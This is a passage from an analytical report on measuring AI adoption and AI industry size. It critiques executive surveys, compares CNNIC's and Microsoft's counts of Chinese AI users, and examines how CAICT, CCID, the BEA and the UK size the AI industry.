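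Our World in Data, a widely used statistics website, charts the AI Index numbers under the title "Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology". Neither the title nor the subtitle mentions that the data come from executives who chose to answer. The notes below the chart say that respondents interpreted "adopted" loosely. They also say that the data were adjusted to ensure each country's contribution to world GDP "is properly represented", which readers could easily take to mean that the companies are representative too.

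News outlets make the same change in one step. Nairametrics' *AI adoption surges to 72% globally in 2024 amid risk concerns* (2024) presented McKinsey's early-2024 figure as adoption by businesses worldwide. Firstpost's *India Inc's AI moment* correctly attributes IBM's 59% figure for India to IT professionals in large organisations, but its headline gives it as the share of Indian enterprises. McKinsey itself makes a similar mistake in its 2026 report, where Tinkoff's commentary describes the 37% of respondents who see some effect of AI on profits as 37% of organisations.

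In 2024, 78% of the about 1,500 managers and other professionals who answered a McKinsey questionnaire said their organisation used AI in at least one function. A government that reads this as a world average and compares it with its own official rate of 15% will wrongly conclude that its firms are far behind.

### What executive surveys are good for

One large survey avoids the problem because its designers did not try to measure adoption. The OECD, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the business school INSEAD surveyed 840 firms in the G7 countries between November 2022 and January 2023, and 167 firms in Brazil. Respondents first read a definition of AI and answered screening questions, and only firms that already used AI took part, so any adoption rate calculated from the sample would be 100%. The organisers also filled quotas of about 30 firms for each combination of country, sector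 (manufacturing or information technology services) and size, and the OECD states that the samples are not statistically representative.

The design suits comparisons between kinds of user. AI was critically important to the core business of 33% of manufacturers with 250 or more employees, compared with about 60% of smaller manufacturers and of IT firms of either size. Each of these groups has 210 firms, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. AI was critically important to 69% of the Japanese firms and 40% of the American ones, but this does not show that Japan is ahead, because if few Japanese firms use AI, those that do may be the ones that need it most.

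Executives also know why their firms use AI and what stands in the way, which telemetry and payment records cannot show. In IBM's survey, the most common barriers were a lack of skills (33%), complex data (25%) and ethical concerns (23%). In the 2026 McKinsey survey, about one in five respondents said operating costs had limited AI use. Respondents to the OECD's survey of small firms cited a lack of time, maintenance costs and gaps in skills. A skewed sample distorts these answers less than it distorts an adoption rate, because a ranking of obstacles among users only requires that the users who respond resemble other users, while an adoption rate depends on how many non-users respond. However, vendors write the list of possible answers and may leave out obstacles they would rather not discuss, such as disappointment with the product.

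Executive surveys are most useful when the same people answer repeatedly, because whatever makes their companies unusual stays roughly the same. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations that used AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported such a reduction. The 552 people who answered both times showed the same pattern, so a change in the sample does not explain the difference. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected cuts in the coming year, but the 2025 forecast was too high, which is a good reason to discount this one.

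McKinsey mentions these 552 people only in a footnote. If it published their answers to every question, they would be much better evidence of change than the full sample, especially on depth of use. For example, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. A repeated panel could show whether the same large companies had expanded their use of agents or whether the rise came from different companies answering the survey.

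## How many people and firms use AI in China

Two estimates of how many people used AI in China in late 2025 differ by a factor of almost four. The *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), reports 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. CNNIC is the state body that manages the country's internet domain names and surveys internet use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts China's AI User Share at 16.3% for the second half of 2025, or about 159 million people aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's figure for the United States was 28.3%, so China was far behind the United States by Microsoft's estimate and well ahead by CNNIC's.

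### How CNNIC counts users

CNNIC interviews people by telephone, calling mobile numbers made by adding random four-digit endings to every mobile prefix in a city. A second sample covers landlines in homes and student dormitories. The survey covers residents aged 6 and over in all 31 provinces and regions of mainland China, and CNNIC weights the answers to match official population figures. Random dialling can reach villagers and pensioners whom an online panel would miss.

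A generative AI user is anyone who used such a product or service at least once in the past six months. Eurostat's period is three months, but six months is still short enough to exclude people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and never returned.

CNNIC gives a margin of error of 0.64 percentage points, which a simple random sample of about 23,000 people would produce. It does not publish the sample size, the response rate or the wording of the questions. The margin covers only random sampling error, and other results in the same survey suggest that the total error is several times larger. The reported share of internet users who shop online fell from 87.9% to 83.2% in 2025, a drop of 37 million shoppers, yet online retail sales grew by 8.6%. A real decline of that size is unlikely, so a change in who answered or in how interviewers asked the questions probably moved the result by several points.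 A five-point error in the share of internet users who use AI would raise or lower the estimated number of AI users by 56 million.

Some respondents also seem to overstate their computer skills. In the survey, 19.2% of internet users claimed at least a basic ability to write a computer program, which would be 216 million people. School coding lessons may account for some of them, but hardly for most. People who exaggerate their programming skills may well exaggerate their AI use too, which would make the 602 million figure too high.

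CNNIC's newer figure is weaker evidence. 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts the number of generative AI users in China at more than 700 million by mid-2026, over 50% of the population, and describes this as an estimate. According to 郑's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), 76.0% of those users asked AI questions, 47.8% used it for images or video, 37.6% for text, and 32.5% for work summaries, minutes or slides. All four shares match the December 2025 survey to the decimal. A fresh sample would almost never reproduce them, so CNNIC must have reused at least some of the older answers, and the 700 million may be a projection.

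### One count, several percentages

The 602 million users make up a different percentage of each possible base.

| Base | Size | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 1,405 million | 42.8% |
| Residents aged 6 and over | 1,342 million | 44.9% |
| Internet users | 1,125 million | 53.5% |

Reporters have confused the share of China's population that uses AI with the share of its internet users. CNNIC reported 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, and Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) correctly gives this as 36.5% of the population. The technology news site TechNode reports the same 36.5% as a share of internet users, but the correct share is about 46%. A reader who multiplied 36.5% by the number of internet users would get about 410 million, more than 100 million too few.

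Even the number of internet users is uncertain. CNNIC's main figure is 80.1% of the population, but an appendix gives 91.8% for the indicator that the UN's telecommunications agency uses to compare countries. CNNIC says it calculated the second figure the way other countries do. If that figure is a share of the whole population, the AI rate among internet users would fall from 53.5% to about 47%. A comparison of Chinese and foreign internet users therefore needs both internet figures to come from the same international series.

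CNNIC's count has to exclude children under 15 and people over 64 to be comparable with Microsoft's. CNNIC publishes the age distribution of both internet users and AI users, so the rate of AI use in each age group can be calculated.

| Age | Internet users | Generative AI users | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 204 million | 159 million | 78% |
| 20–29 | 144 million | 128 million | 89% |
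| 30–39 | 208 million | 132 million | 64% |
| 40–49 | 181 million | 91 million | 50% |
| 50–59 | 214 million | 61 million | 28% |
| 60 and over | 173 million | 31 million | 18% |

Users aged 20 to 59 total 412 million. If about 65 million of the youngest group are 15 or over and half of the oldest group are under 65, China has roughly 490 million users aged 15 to 64. That is about 50% of the age group, three times Microsoft's 16.3%. Using the same age range for both figures widens the gap because the denominator of CNNIC's 42.8% includes small children and the very old.

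China's rates for young people are high by international standards. The Chinese rate for people in their twenties was 89%, compared with Eurostat's 64% for people aged 16 to 24. The Chinese rate covers only internet users, a longer period and a later date, so it could be right, but it leaves little room for further growth in that group.

### Testing the explanations

Part of the difference comes from the period. CNNIC counts use within six months, while Microsoft works from monthly records. Data from QuestMobile, a Chinese company that tracks the use of phone apps, make it possible to estimate how many people use AI in a given month. According to figures that CNNIC reprints, the total time spent in generative AI apps rose by 510 million hours between December 2024 and December 2025, an increase of 176.7%. The total must therefore have grown from 289 million to about 800 million hours. The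 average user of a standalone AI app spent 143.2 minutes a month in it, or 2.39 hours. Dividing one by the other gives

800 million hours / 2.39 hours per user ≈ 335 million monthly users.

In CNNIC's survey, 86.0% of AI users, or 518 million people, had used an AI app in the past six months. So only about 65% of them were active in December, assuming that QuestMobile's total and average cover the same apps. If the total also includes AI functions inside other apps, the number of monthly users would be lower. Applying the 65% to the 490 million working-age users gives about 320 million, still twice Microsoft's figure.

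Phone apps explain much of the remaining shortfall, because Microsoft estimates phone use from web traffic. In China, 99.6% of internet users go online by phone and only about a third use a desktop computer. CNNIC's respondents were 3.5 times as likely to have used an AI app on a phone as an AI program installed on a computer (86.0% against 24.7%). If Microsoft's calculation assumed equal mobile and desktop traffic in China, using a ratio of 3.5 instead would raise the AI User Share from 16% to about 36%. If it already assumed twice as much mobile traffic, the share would rise to 24%. This correction is crude, but the phone estimate alone could account for most of the shortfall.

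AI built into other products is a weaker explanation. Chinese search engines, shopping sites and social networks have all added AI functions, and the social network Weibo reported more than 70 million monthly users of its AI search in the third quarter of 2025. But if 86.0% of CNNIC's users have used an AI app, at most 14%, or 84 million people, use AI only through other products, including phone assistants and AI websites. Without them, CNNIC's count would still be 518 million. A few respondents may have called Baidu's search app an AI app, which would weaken this argument. CNNIC doesn't count everyone who is shown an AI-written answer, because 782 million people use search engines, far more than its total for AI.

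Microsoft also has little data on China, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, which may have pulled its estimate toward the global average. The published Chinese figures for the two halves of 2025, 15.4% and 16.3%, are almost identical to the world figures of 15.1% and 16.3%. The match may be a coincidence, because later steps in the formula would normally make the Chinese and world figures differ, but it means there is no sign that the Chinese figures reflect strong local information.

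Microsoft misses much of the Chinese market. The clearest sign is its estimate that DeepSeek has an 89% share there. It does not track the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao and Kimi. China's internet regulator had registered 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025. TechNode reports that over 90% of users rely mainly on domestic models, so Microsoft's good coverage of American chatbots does little to fill the gap.

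The omission of Doubao would also explain why Microsoft's figure for China fell from 20% after DeepSeek's launch to 16.3% in the second half of 2025. If AI use had fallen, the time spent in AI apps, as measured by QuestMobile, would not have nearly tripled over the year. More likely, new users who started with DeepSeek moved to apps that Microsoft does not count. CNNIC's count of users grew by 141.7% over the same twelve months, a little less than QuestMobile's hours, as expected if the average user also spent somewhat more time with AI. QuestMobile's data, which do not depend on people's memory or honesty, therefore support CNNIC's growth rate.

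### The claim about manufacturers

Evidence on firms is much poorer. Wei Wei, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said at a conference in December 2026 that AI use among major manufacturing enterprises had exceeded 30%, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). 郑 gives the same figure for June 2026, citing CNNIC's report on generative AI.

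The English word "major" is misleading. The Chinese text refers to manufacturers "above designated size", an official category for firms with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). A factory with a few dozen workers can qualify. The ministry's 30% is a share of this group, which makes up less than 1% of Chinese firms. China has roughly half a million industrial firms above the threshold, while CNNIC counts 64.7 million small and medium-sized enterprises in all sectors, of which 73.6% are micro-enterprises.

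Neither account cites a survey, describes a sample or defines AI. The ministry might count a factory that uses one camera system to detect scratches, or it might require AI in several stages of production. It is also unclear whether inspectors, local governments or the firms supplied the data. Xinhua links the figure to a campaign to bring AI into manufacturing that began in late 2025, so officials had a reason to report progress to their superiors. Because of these gaps, the 30% cannot be compared with the American manufacturing rate of about 12% in late 2025 or the EU rate of 30% for medium-sized firms in all sectors.

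Another widely quoted figure conflicts with the ministry's. The share of Chinese industrial firms using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to a survey by the market-research firm IDC that CNNIC cites. The ministry's figure should be higher than IDC's, because it covers AI of any kind and is from a year later. Both could be true only if IDC surveyed a very different group, most likely larger companies that already buy a lot of technology. The fivefold rise in one year also suggests that IDC changed its sample or its question. CNNIC published both figures within eight months without explaining the difference.

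The independent surveys come from consultancies and vendors. Their adoption rates range from IBM's 50% for China to McKinsey's 88% for Greater China, and their results conflict on whether Chinese firms are ahead of American ones in adoption.

CNNIC could produce a better figure at little cost by asking employees whether their employer uses AI. Its latest survey included more than 10,000 company employees, 5,687 of them at small and medium-sized enterprises, and already covered their employer's business conditions, staff numbers and pay. The added question would give a rate for ordinary Chinese workplaces from a random sample. The rate would be employment-weighted, and some employees would not know the answer, but worker surveys in Europe and the United States have the same limitations.

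### Does China spread technology slowly?

Some researchers doubt that Chinese firms adopt new technology as fast as the headline figures imply. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is worse at spreading inventions through its economy than at making them. He argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity or AI makes a country richer and more powerful mainly when ordinary firms in many industries learn to use it. He thinks this depends more on widespread engineering skills and links between universities and companies than on a few leading laboratories. As a warning, he cites the Soviet Union, which did well in research but poorly at diffusion.

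Ding's argument is about production, so the fast growth in consumer use does not refute it. The number of users rose from 249 million to 602 million in a year, and discounting CNNIC's level does not change the growth much, but chatbots on phones spread without any help from engineers or managers. Adoption by businesses matters more here, and the Chinese data on it are less impressive. After two decades of online commerce, 83.2% of internet users shop online, but only 45.5% of employees at small and medium-sized enterprises say their company does any business online.

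AI users show a similar pattern. Students make up 30.1% of them and factory workers 1.3%, or about 8 million people in a country with around 100 million manufacturing jobs. CNNIC puts managers, clerks and engineers at manufacturers in other categories, so the 1.3% understates AI use in industry. Still, it suggests that few workers on the shop floor use AI, except where it is built into machines.

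The best evidence against a diffusion deficit is the volume of computation. By June 2025 China was using more than 30 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day, according to an official figure in CNNIC's report, over 300 times as many as a year and a half earlier. That is about 58,000 tokens a day for each of that month's 515 million users, equivalent to tens of thousands of words. People who spend a few minutes a day in a chatbot don't get through that much text, so software must consume most of it, in search engines, customer service, coding tools and business systems. Some Chinese companies therefore use AI heavily, but the figure doesn't measure how many, and a handful of internet giants could account for nearly all of the use. That would be consistent with Ding's argument.

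Ding's thesis also predates the rapid growth of 2025, and it rests largely on evidence about older technologies and general indicators of innovation. A random-sample survey of Chinese firms using the same question as the EU enterprise survey would test the thesis directly for AI. Until one exists, the thesis is a good reason to doubt that fast adoption by the public means fast adoption by firms, but it is not evidence of a particular adoption rate.

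### The range for people and for firms

The survey and app data together support a fairly narrow range for the number of people using AI, once the period and age group are specified. The lower end of the monthly range counts only users of standalone AI apps. The upper end adds people who use AI in other ways, assuming they make up the same 14% as in CNNIC's survey.

| Use of generative AI in China, end of 2025 | People | Share of the group |
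|---|---|---|
| At least once in six months, all ages | 500–600 million | 36–43% |
| At least once a month, all ages | 335–390 million | 24–28% |
| At least once a month, aged 15–64 | 270–320 million | 28–33% |

The lower end of the first row allows for an error of several points and some exaggeration by respondents. The last row is the closest match to Microsoft's measure and is about twice Microsoft's 16.3% for China. It is level with or slightly above Microsoft's 28.3% for the United States. That American figure is probably too low as well, so the Chinese public was probably not far ahead of the American public at the end of 2025 and may have been slightly behind. If monthly use then grew as fast as CNNIC's total, which rose 16% in half a year, the Chinese rate for people aged 15 to 64 would have been 33% to 38% in mid-2026. IT之家 gives 33.0% for the United States in the second quarter.

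The evidence on firms supports only a rough estimate for larger manufacturers. Perhaps 30% of those with at least 20 million yuan in revenue use some form of AI, but how the figure defines AI use is unknown. Smaller factories almost certainly use it less, as they do in Europe. Service firms may use it more, since professional services lead manufacturing by a wide margin in the United States. The published figures therefore don't show whether the rate for all Chinese firms is above or below the EU's 20%.

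## How governments measure the size of an AI industry

The size of an AI industry is hard to measure, even though companies keep accounts, because statistical offices sort companies into industries and AI is not one of them. The United States has no official figure for its AI industry. China has two, from institutes under the same ministry, and one is about four times as large as the other.

### Why national accounts show no AI industry

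National accounts measure what each industry produces by its value added, which avoids counting the same output twice:

value added = output − purchases from other firms

GDP is the sum of value added over all industries. National accountants place each business unit in one industry, based on the activity that adds the most value, as Peng, Peng and Chen explain in *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, a study of how China could measure AI. If 70% of a unit's value added comes from online advertising and 30% from renting out AI models, all of its value added counts as advertising. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully separate AI into its own industry, because its production is complex and reaches into almost every other industry.

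The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates American GDP. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) traced three hypothetical transactions through the national accounts to find out where AI is counted.

| Transaction | Spending in the accounts | Value added in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A telecoms company pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI | $100 of investment in software | $80 in computer systems design, $20 among the firm's suppliers |
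| The telecoms company develops the program itself | $50 of investment in research, $50 in software | $100 in telecommunications |
| A software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, then sells a program for $100 | $100 of investment in software | $75 in computer systems design, $25 at the AI provider |

GDP rises by $100 each time, but the actual accounts have no separate line for AI. AI is hardest to see in the second transaction, because no sale takes place and all the value added is counted under telecommunications. A country whose banks, carmakers and shops built their own AI could produce a great deal of it without having any AI companies.

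In the third transaction the AI provider does make a sale, but Highfill and colleagues warn against treating its $25 as the value of AI in the finished program. If the code generator makes the programmers faster, the gain ends up in the software firm's profit, where accountants can't tell it from any other profit. The two firms' sales add up to $125, although together they added only $100 of value. The extra $25 comes from counting the code generator twice, once when the provider sells it and again in the price of the program.

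Peng and colleagues report that in 2021, advisers on the international rules for national accounts proposed treating AI as a kind of software and naming it in the asset category for software and databases. A separate figure within that category would show how much firms invest in AI, including AI they build for themselves. The change would not create an AI industry in the accounts, because a telecoms company that builds its own AI would still be classified under telecommunications.

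### What an American figure would require

BEA uses satellite accounts to measure activities that cut across industries. Its staff identify the relevant products across the economy, estimate what share of each belongs to the activity, and sum the value added. Using this method, BEA estimated that the marine economy made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0%.

For AI, the second step is the hard one. BEA's product tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking, but they have no category that contains only AI. They group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. Highfill and colleagues reviewed the sources that might help to separate them and found serious drawbacks in all of them. The financial reports of large chip companies such as Nvidia give revenue, but may not separate American production from foreign. Employment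 data show how many data scientists a software company has, but data scientists also do non-AI work, so the data could give only an upper limit on the company's AI work.

Governments have occasionally surveyed firms about AI production. In one survey, about 0.5% of private firms said they had sold AI technology between 2016 and 2018. In another, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research in 2019. The questions have not appeared consistently since, and both surveys predate ChatGPT.

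BEA would also have to decide whether to count data centre construction as AI production, which could change the total greatly because companies are building so many data centres. AI demand has pushed up the prices of chips and servers, so part of any growth in sales would come from higher prices rather than more production.

A new satellite account often takes years and usually needs money from Congress or another agency. An AI account would probably also depend on commercial data. BEA has used estimates from the market-research firm IDC to value cloud services in its digital economy account, and Highfill and colleagues name another IDC product as a possible source of data on AI hardware.

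### China's core AI industry

China's most quoted figure for the size of its AI industry comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, up 40% from 2024, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). Officials call this the core AI industry, to distinguish it from industries that use AI.

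CAICT divides the total into three layers: foundations such as chips, computing power and data; AI models and the software frameworks for building them; and applications. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives each layer's sales in 2024, and 中国网's *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%* (2026) gives the growth rates for 2025.

| Layer | Sales in 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2025 | Implied sales in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share according to CAICT |
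|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 309.9 | 59% | 493 | 38% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91 | 7% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691 | 55% |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 | 100% |

The implied total matches CAICT's 40% growth and comes within a percentage point of its shares, so the institute seems to have used the same method in both years. Half of the increase came from the foundations and only a sixth from models.

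Model developers, the companies that most people think of as the AI industry, are in the smallest layer. Its 7 percent share of 1.2 trillion yuan is 84 billion yuan, or about $12 billion. Because CAICT gives its total only as "more than" 1.2 trillion, the true figure for this layer is probably nearer the 91 billion yuan in the table, or about $13 billion.

CAICT calls its measure 规模, which means only "scale", but TechNode describes the layer figures as revenue, so the 1.2 trillion yuan is sales, not value added. Adding sales across layers repeats the double counting in BEA's third example. When a chip company sells to a cloud provider, which sells computing time to a model developer, which sells access to an app company, the price of the chip contributes to sales three times.

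Applications are the largest layer and the hardest to interpret. TechNode attributes the layer's growth in 2024 to AI-equipped smartphones, computers and connected cars. The price of these products covers more than their AI, so the total depends heavily on whether CAICT counts all of it or only a part. China shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. At an assumed average price of 3,000 yuan, they would have cost about 300 billion yuan. The ministry expected the whole core industry to exceed 750 billion yuan in the same six months, according to 中国网's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026). If applications were still 55% of that, a rough calculation puts devices at full price at almost three-quarters of the layer.

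### One total, announced for a year

Chinese officials and state media have presented the 1.2 trillion yuan figure as new at least four times. In December 2025, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reported that CAICT expected the industry to reach that size. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026) repeated the forecast in January. By early March, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, was stating it as fact, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). CAICT published the figure as an estimate in August, and in December 2026 another ministry official said the industry "has surpassed" 1.2 trillion yuan, without naming a year.

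The December 2026 figure is almost certainly the total for 2025. A week earlier, an official from the same department of the ministry had given the figure of 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, and at that rate the full year would total 1.5 trillion. A reader who took the December figure as the total for 2026 would conclude that the industry had not grown.

Li's statement in March also came before most companies could have reported their results, since Chinese listed companies have until the end of April to publish their annual accounts. The figure Li gave as fact was therefore probably still CAICT's forecast. The August figure may not be much more reliable. It is described as 经测算 ("by calculation") and matches the forecast from the previous December. CAICT may have forecast well or run much the same calculation again.

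The ministry's 30% for AI use among larger manufacturers has been cited for just as long, since Li had already given it in March as the figure for the end of 2025.

If the industry had kept growing steadily at 40% a year, its sales in the first half of 2026 would have been about 820 billion yuan. The ministry's figure of "more than 750 billion" for that period therefore suggests that growth has slowed somewhat, unless Chinese AI companies make most of their sales late in the year or the official rounded down by a lot.

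### A second Chinese total, four times as large

Another of the ministry's research institutes, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), measures the "core industries of the smart economy". Revenue in these industries rose from 2.0 trillion yuan in 2023 to 4.77 trillion in 2025, and CCID forecasts 12.6 trillion yuan ($1.83 trillion) for 2030, according to Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. Ma's article calls these industries "China's AI core industry", almost the same words that officials use for CAICT's 1.2 trillion. Comparing CAICT's figure for 2025 with CCID's for 2030 would give growth of 950% in five years, whereas CCID's own figures give 164%.

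CCID researchers 高, 马 and colleagues start from China's official list of industries. They select 91 categories in 12 fields that make smart products or provide smart services, sort the fields into five degrees of "intelligence", and multiply revenue by a coefficient for each degree. Smart products account for 3.19 trillion yuan of the result and services for 1.58 trillion.

The total depends on the coefficients. If an industry has 5 trillion yuan in sales and CCID gives it a coefficient of 10%, it adds 0.5 trillion yuan to the total. If the researchers decide two years later that the industry has become smarter and raise the coefficient to 30%, it adds 1.5 trillion yuan, even if its sales haven't changed. CCID bases the coefficients on its own industry research, so an outsider would find it hard to say whether 10% or 30% was right.

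The forecast probably relies on this kind of reclassification too. CCID expects the smart economy to make up 25.1% of the digital industries' revenue in 2030 and 47.7% in 2035, when it reaches 29.6 trillion yuan. Dividing the smart economy's revenue by its share puts the revenue of all digital industries at about 50 trillion yuan in 2030 and 62 trillion in 2035. Revenue outside the smart economy therefore falls from about 38 trillion yuan to 32 trillion. Much of the smart economy's growth after 2030 consists of ordinary digital products becoming smart ones, which could happen largely through relabeling.

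Both institutes add up sales, whereas GDP counts value added, so neither figure is a share of GDP. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the value added of the broader digital economy's core industries at 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. CCID's shares imply digital revenue of about 35 trillion yuan in 2025. If the two definitions of the digital economy are similar, value added is roughly 40% of sales. At that ratio, CAICT's 1.27 trillion yuan of sales would correspond to about 0.5 trillion yuan of value added, or 0.4% of GDP. Dividing the sales figure by GDP gives 0.9%.

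### How statisticians find AI firms

Before they can add up any sales, statisticians need a list of AI companies. Zhu, Geng and He, one of whom works at the research institute of China's statistical office, describe a way to build this list in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. The list includes every company in industries that count entirely as AI. For the remaining industries, a computer searches companies' descriptions of their main business for 110 keywords, and government departments check the matches.

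The results are very broad. The keywords include "deep learning" and "speech recognition", but also "database", "blockchain" and "computer programming". The catalogue of whole industries for Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, includes all chip design and manufacturing, computer assembly, internet access, digital content for animation and games, and every kind of internet platform, so washing machine chips and online games count as AI.

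Such a list also makes the industry's growth look slower, because it includes many mature businesses. When Zhu and colleagues applied the method to an unnamed Chinese region, profits fell by 2.1% in 2024 and revenue rose by 11.6%, compared with the 24% that CAICT reported for the whole country.

Peng and colleagues propose an even wider boundary. Their list has a category for industries that apply AI, which includes smart farming and parts of beekeeping and rabbit breeding. They would count only the AI-related part of each industry, but someone would have to estimate its size.

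The British government commissions a regular study of its AI sector, in which researchers use business databases and company websites to find individual companies that sell AI products or services. They distinguish dedicated companies, whose main business is AI, from diversified ones, which also sell other things, and try to count only AI-related revenue. The study for 2024 found about 5,900 companies with £24 billion in AI revenue and £12 billion in value added. Publishing both amounts avoids the confusion that surrounds the Chinese totals. The number of companies found had risen by more than half in a year, probably because of better searching as well as new firms.

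Company counts from different countries can't be used to rank them, because the counts define an AI company differently. CAICT counted more than 5,300 AI companies in China in September 2025, fewer than the British study found in the UK, which has a twentieth of the population. CAICT's count had risen to 6,600 by June 2026. Even before 2019, 0.5% of private firms in the American survey said they had sold AI technology, which would be roughly 25,000 to 30,000 companies nationwide. CAICT says China has 15% of the world's AI companies, which implies a world total of 44,000 in 2026. A world count that used the American survey's definition would be far higher.

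Some governments don't measure the size of their AI industry themselves. Japan's communications ministry took the AI market figures in its 2026 white paper from two commercial providers, Statista and IDC (総務省, *AIの動向*). The figure for Japan, 308 billion yen (about $2 billion) for 2025, covers only software platforms for AI. Comparing it with CAICT's $177 billion would make China's industry almost 90 times as large as Japan's, but CAICT's figure includes phones and cars, while the Japanese figure excludes even chips.

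### Dividing the sales of a mixed firm

Large technology companies sell AI alongside other products, so estimates of the industry's size depend more on how statisticians divide these companies' revenue than on how they identify the companies. For example, if a phone maker has sales of 100 billion yuan, including 5 billion that customers pay for AI features, it could add anywhere from 5 billion to 100 billion yuan to the total, depending on the rule used.

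| Rule | Sales that count as AI (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| National accounts: the firm belongs to the industry of its main product | 0 |
| All sales of any firm on the list | 100 |
| A coefficient for the whole industry, here 40% | 40 |
| An estimate of the firm's own AI sales | 5 |

Zhu and colleagues count all of a company's operating revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. CCID uses coefficients, and the British study tries to estimate the share of revenue that comes from AI. The British approach is the best in principle, but few companies report AI sales separately, and a phone maker may not know what its customers would have paid for the same phone without AI.

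CAICT has led the drafting of two Chinese industry standards, one defining the AI sector and one for identifying AI companies. According to China Daily, they should give statisticians, policymakers and businesses a common basis. Chinese provinces would benefit most, because if each keeps its own list, as Zhejiang does, their totals can't be added together or compared. Five provinces, including Beijing and Zhejiang, account for more than 80% of CAICT's total, and Beijing alone aims for an AI industry of over 550 billion yuan in 2026 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*, 2026).

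The standards' effect on the national figure depends on how they treat mixed firms. If a company had to earn most of its revenue from AI, makers of phones and cars would drop out, and applications could lose most of their 691 billion yuan. If making any AI product were enough, the total could rise well above 1.2 trillion yuan. Either rule would break the series, so CAICT would need to recalculate earlier years to keep its growth rates meaningful. Standards for identifying companies would not convert sales into value added, and they would help comparisons with other countries only if those countries adopted them.

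### Gross and net revenue

Comparing only companies that sell just AI avoids the problem of mixed firms, but their reported revenue still depends on accounting choices. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that it was $20 billion lower. The higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which Anthropic also includes in its revenue.

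The difference arises when a customer buys a model through another company, such as a cloud provider. Suppose the customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $30. Gross revenue counts the full $100 as the developer's sales, while net revenue counts only the $70 that the developer receives. Companies have reasons for choosing either method, and neither is wrong. But OpenAI's gross figure was 40% higher than its net figure, so comparing one company's net revenue with another's gross revenue can easily reverse their ranking.

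Adding up gross revenue across an industry can count the same money twice. If a developer reports $100 from a sale through a cloud provider, and the provider also reports the $30 it kept, the total is $130 for a $100 purchase. Value added avoids this because the developer subtracts the $30 as a payment to another firm. Annualized revenue also distorts comparisons, because for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the revenue of the past year. A table that put OpenAI's annualized revenue next to CAICT's total for a calendar year would favour the United States.

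### Is the American industry larger than the Chinese one?

Official statistics cannot be used to compare the US and Chinese AI industries, because the United States has no official total comparable to CAICT's. Substituting a commercial estimate gives implausible results. Japan's white paper gives a figure of $244 billion for the world AI market in 2025. CAICT's $177 billion for China would be 72% of that, and CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan (about $690 billion) would be almost three times the world market.

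If AI chips are part of the definition, company accounts show that the American AI industry is larger than China's, and no plausible correction for double counting or mixed firms would reverse the order. China's whole core AI industry had sales of about $124 billion in 2024, according to TechNode. Nvidia alone had sales of $130 billion in its financial year to January 2025, about $115 billion of which came from products for data centres. China's total includes phones, computers and cars as well as chips, so an American total on the same definition would also include Apple, Microsoft, Google and many others.

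It is also fairly safe to conclude that the United States leads in models. China's model and framework layer had sales of about $13 billion in 2025. If sales grew by another 189% in 2026, they would reach about $39 billion, still less than the lower estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue, $50 billion, and OpenAI is only one American developer. The comparison is imperfect because CAICT may class chatbot subscriptions as applications, and because Chinese companies give away many of their models or use them inside their own products. Sales therefore understate how much AI China produces, though they are a fair measure of what its model developers earn.

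The evidence does not show which country is ahead in AI applications. China makes a large share of the world's phones and electric cars, so it might well lead if the full price of these products were counted, and fall far behind if only the value of the AI in them were.

The size of the overall American lead depends on whether the comparison covers companies or territory. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and much of its revenue comes from abroad. U.S. GDP would count only the work done in the United States. A comparison by value added could still show a wider American lead than one by sales, because Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, while companies that assemble phones keep far less.

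## Market-size estimates sold by research firms
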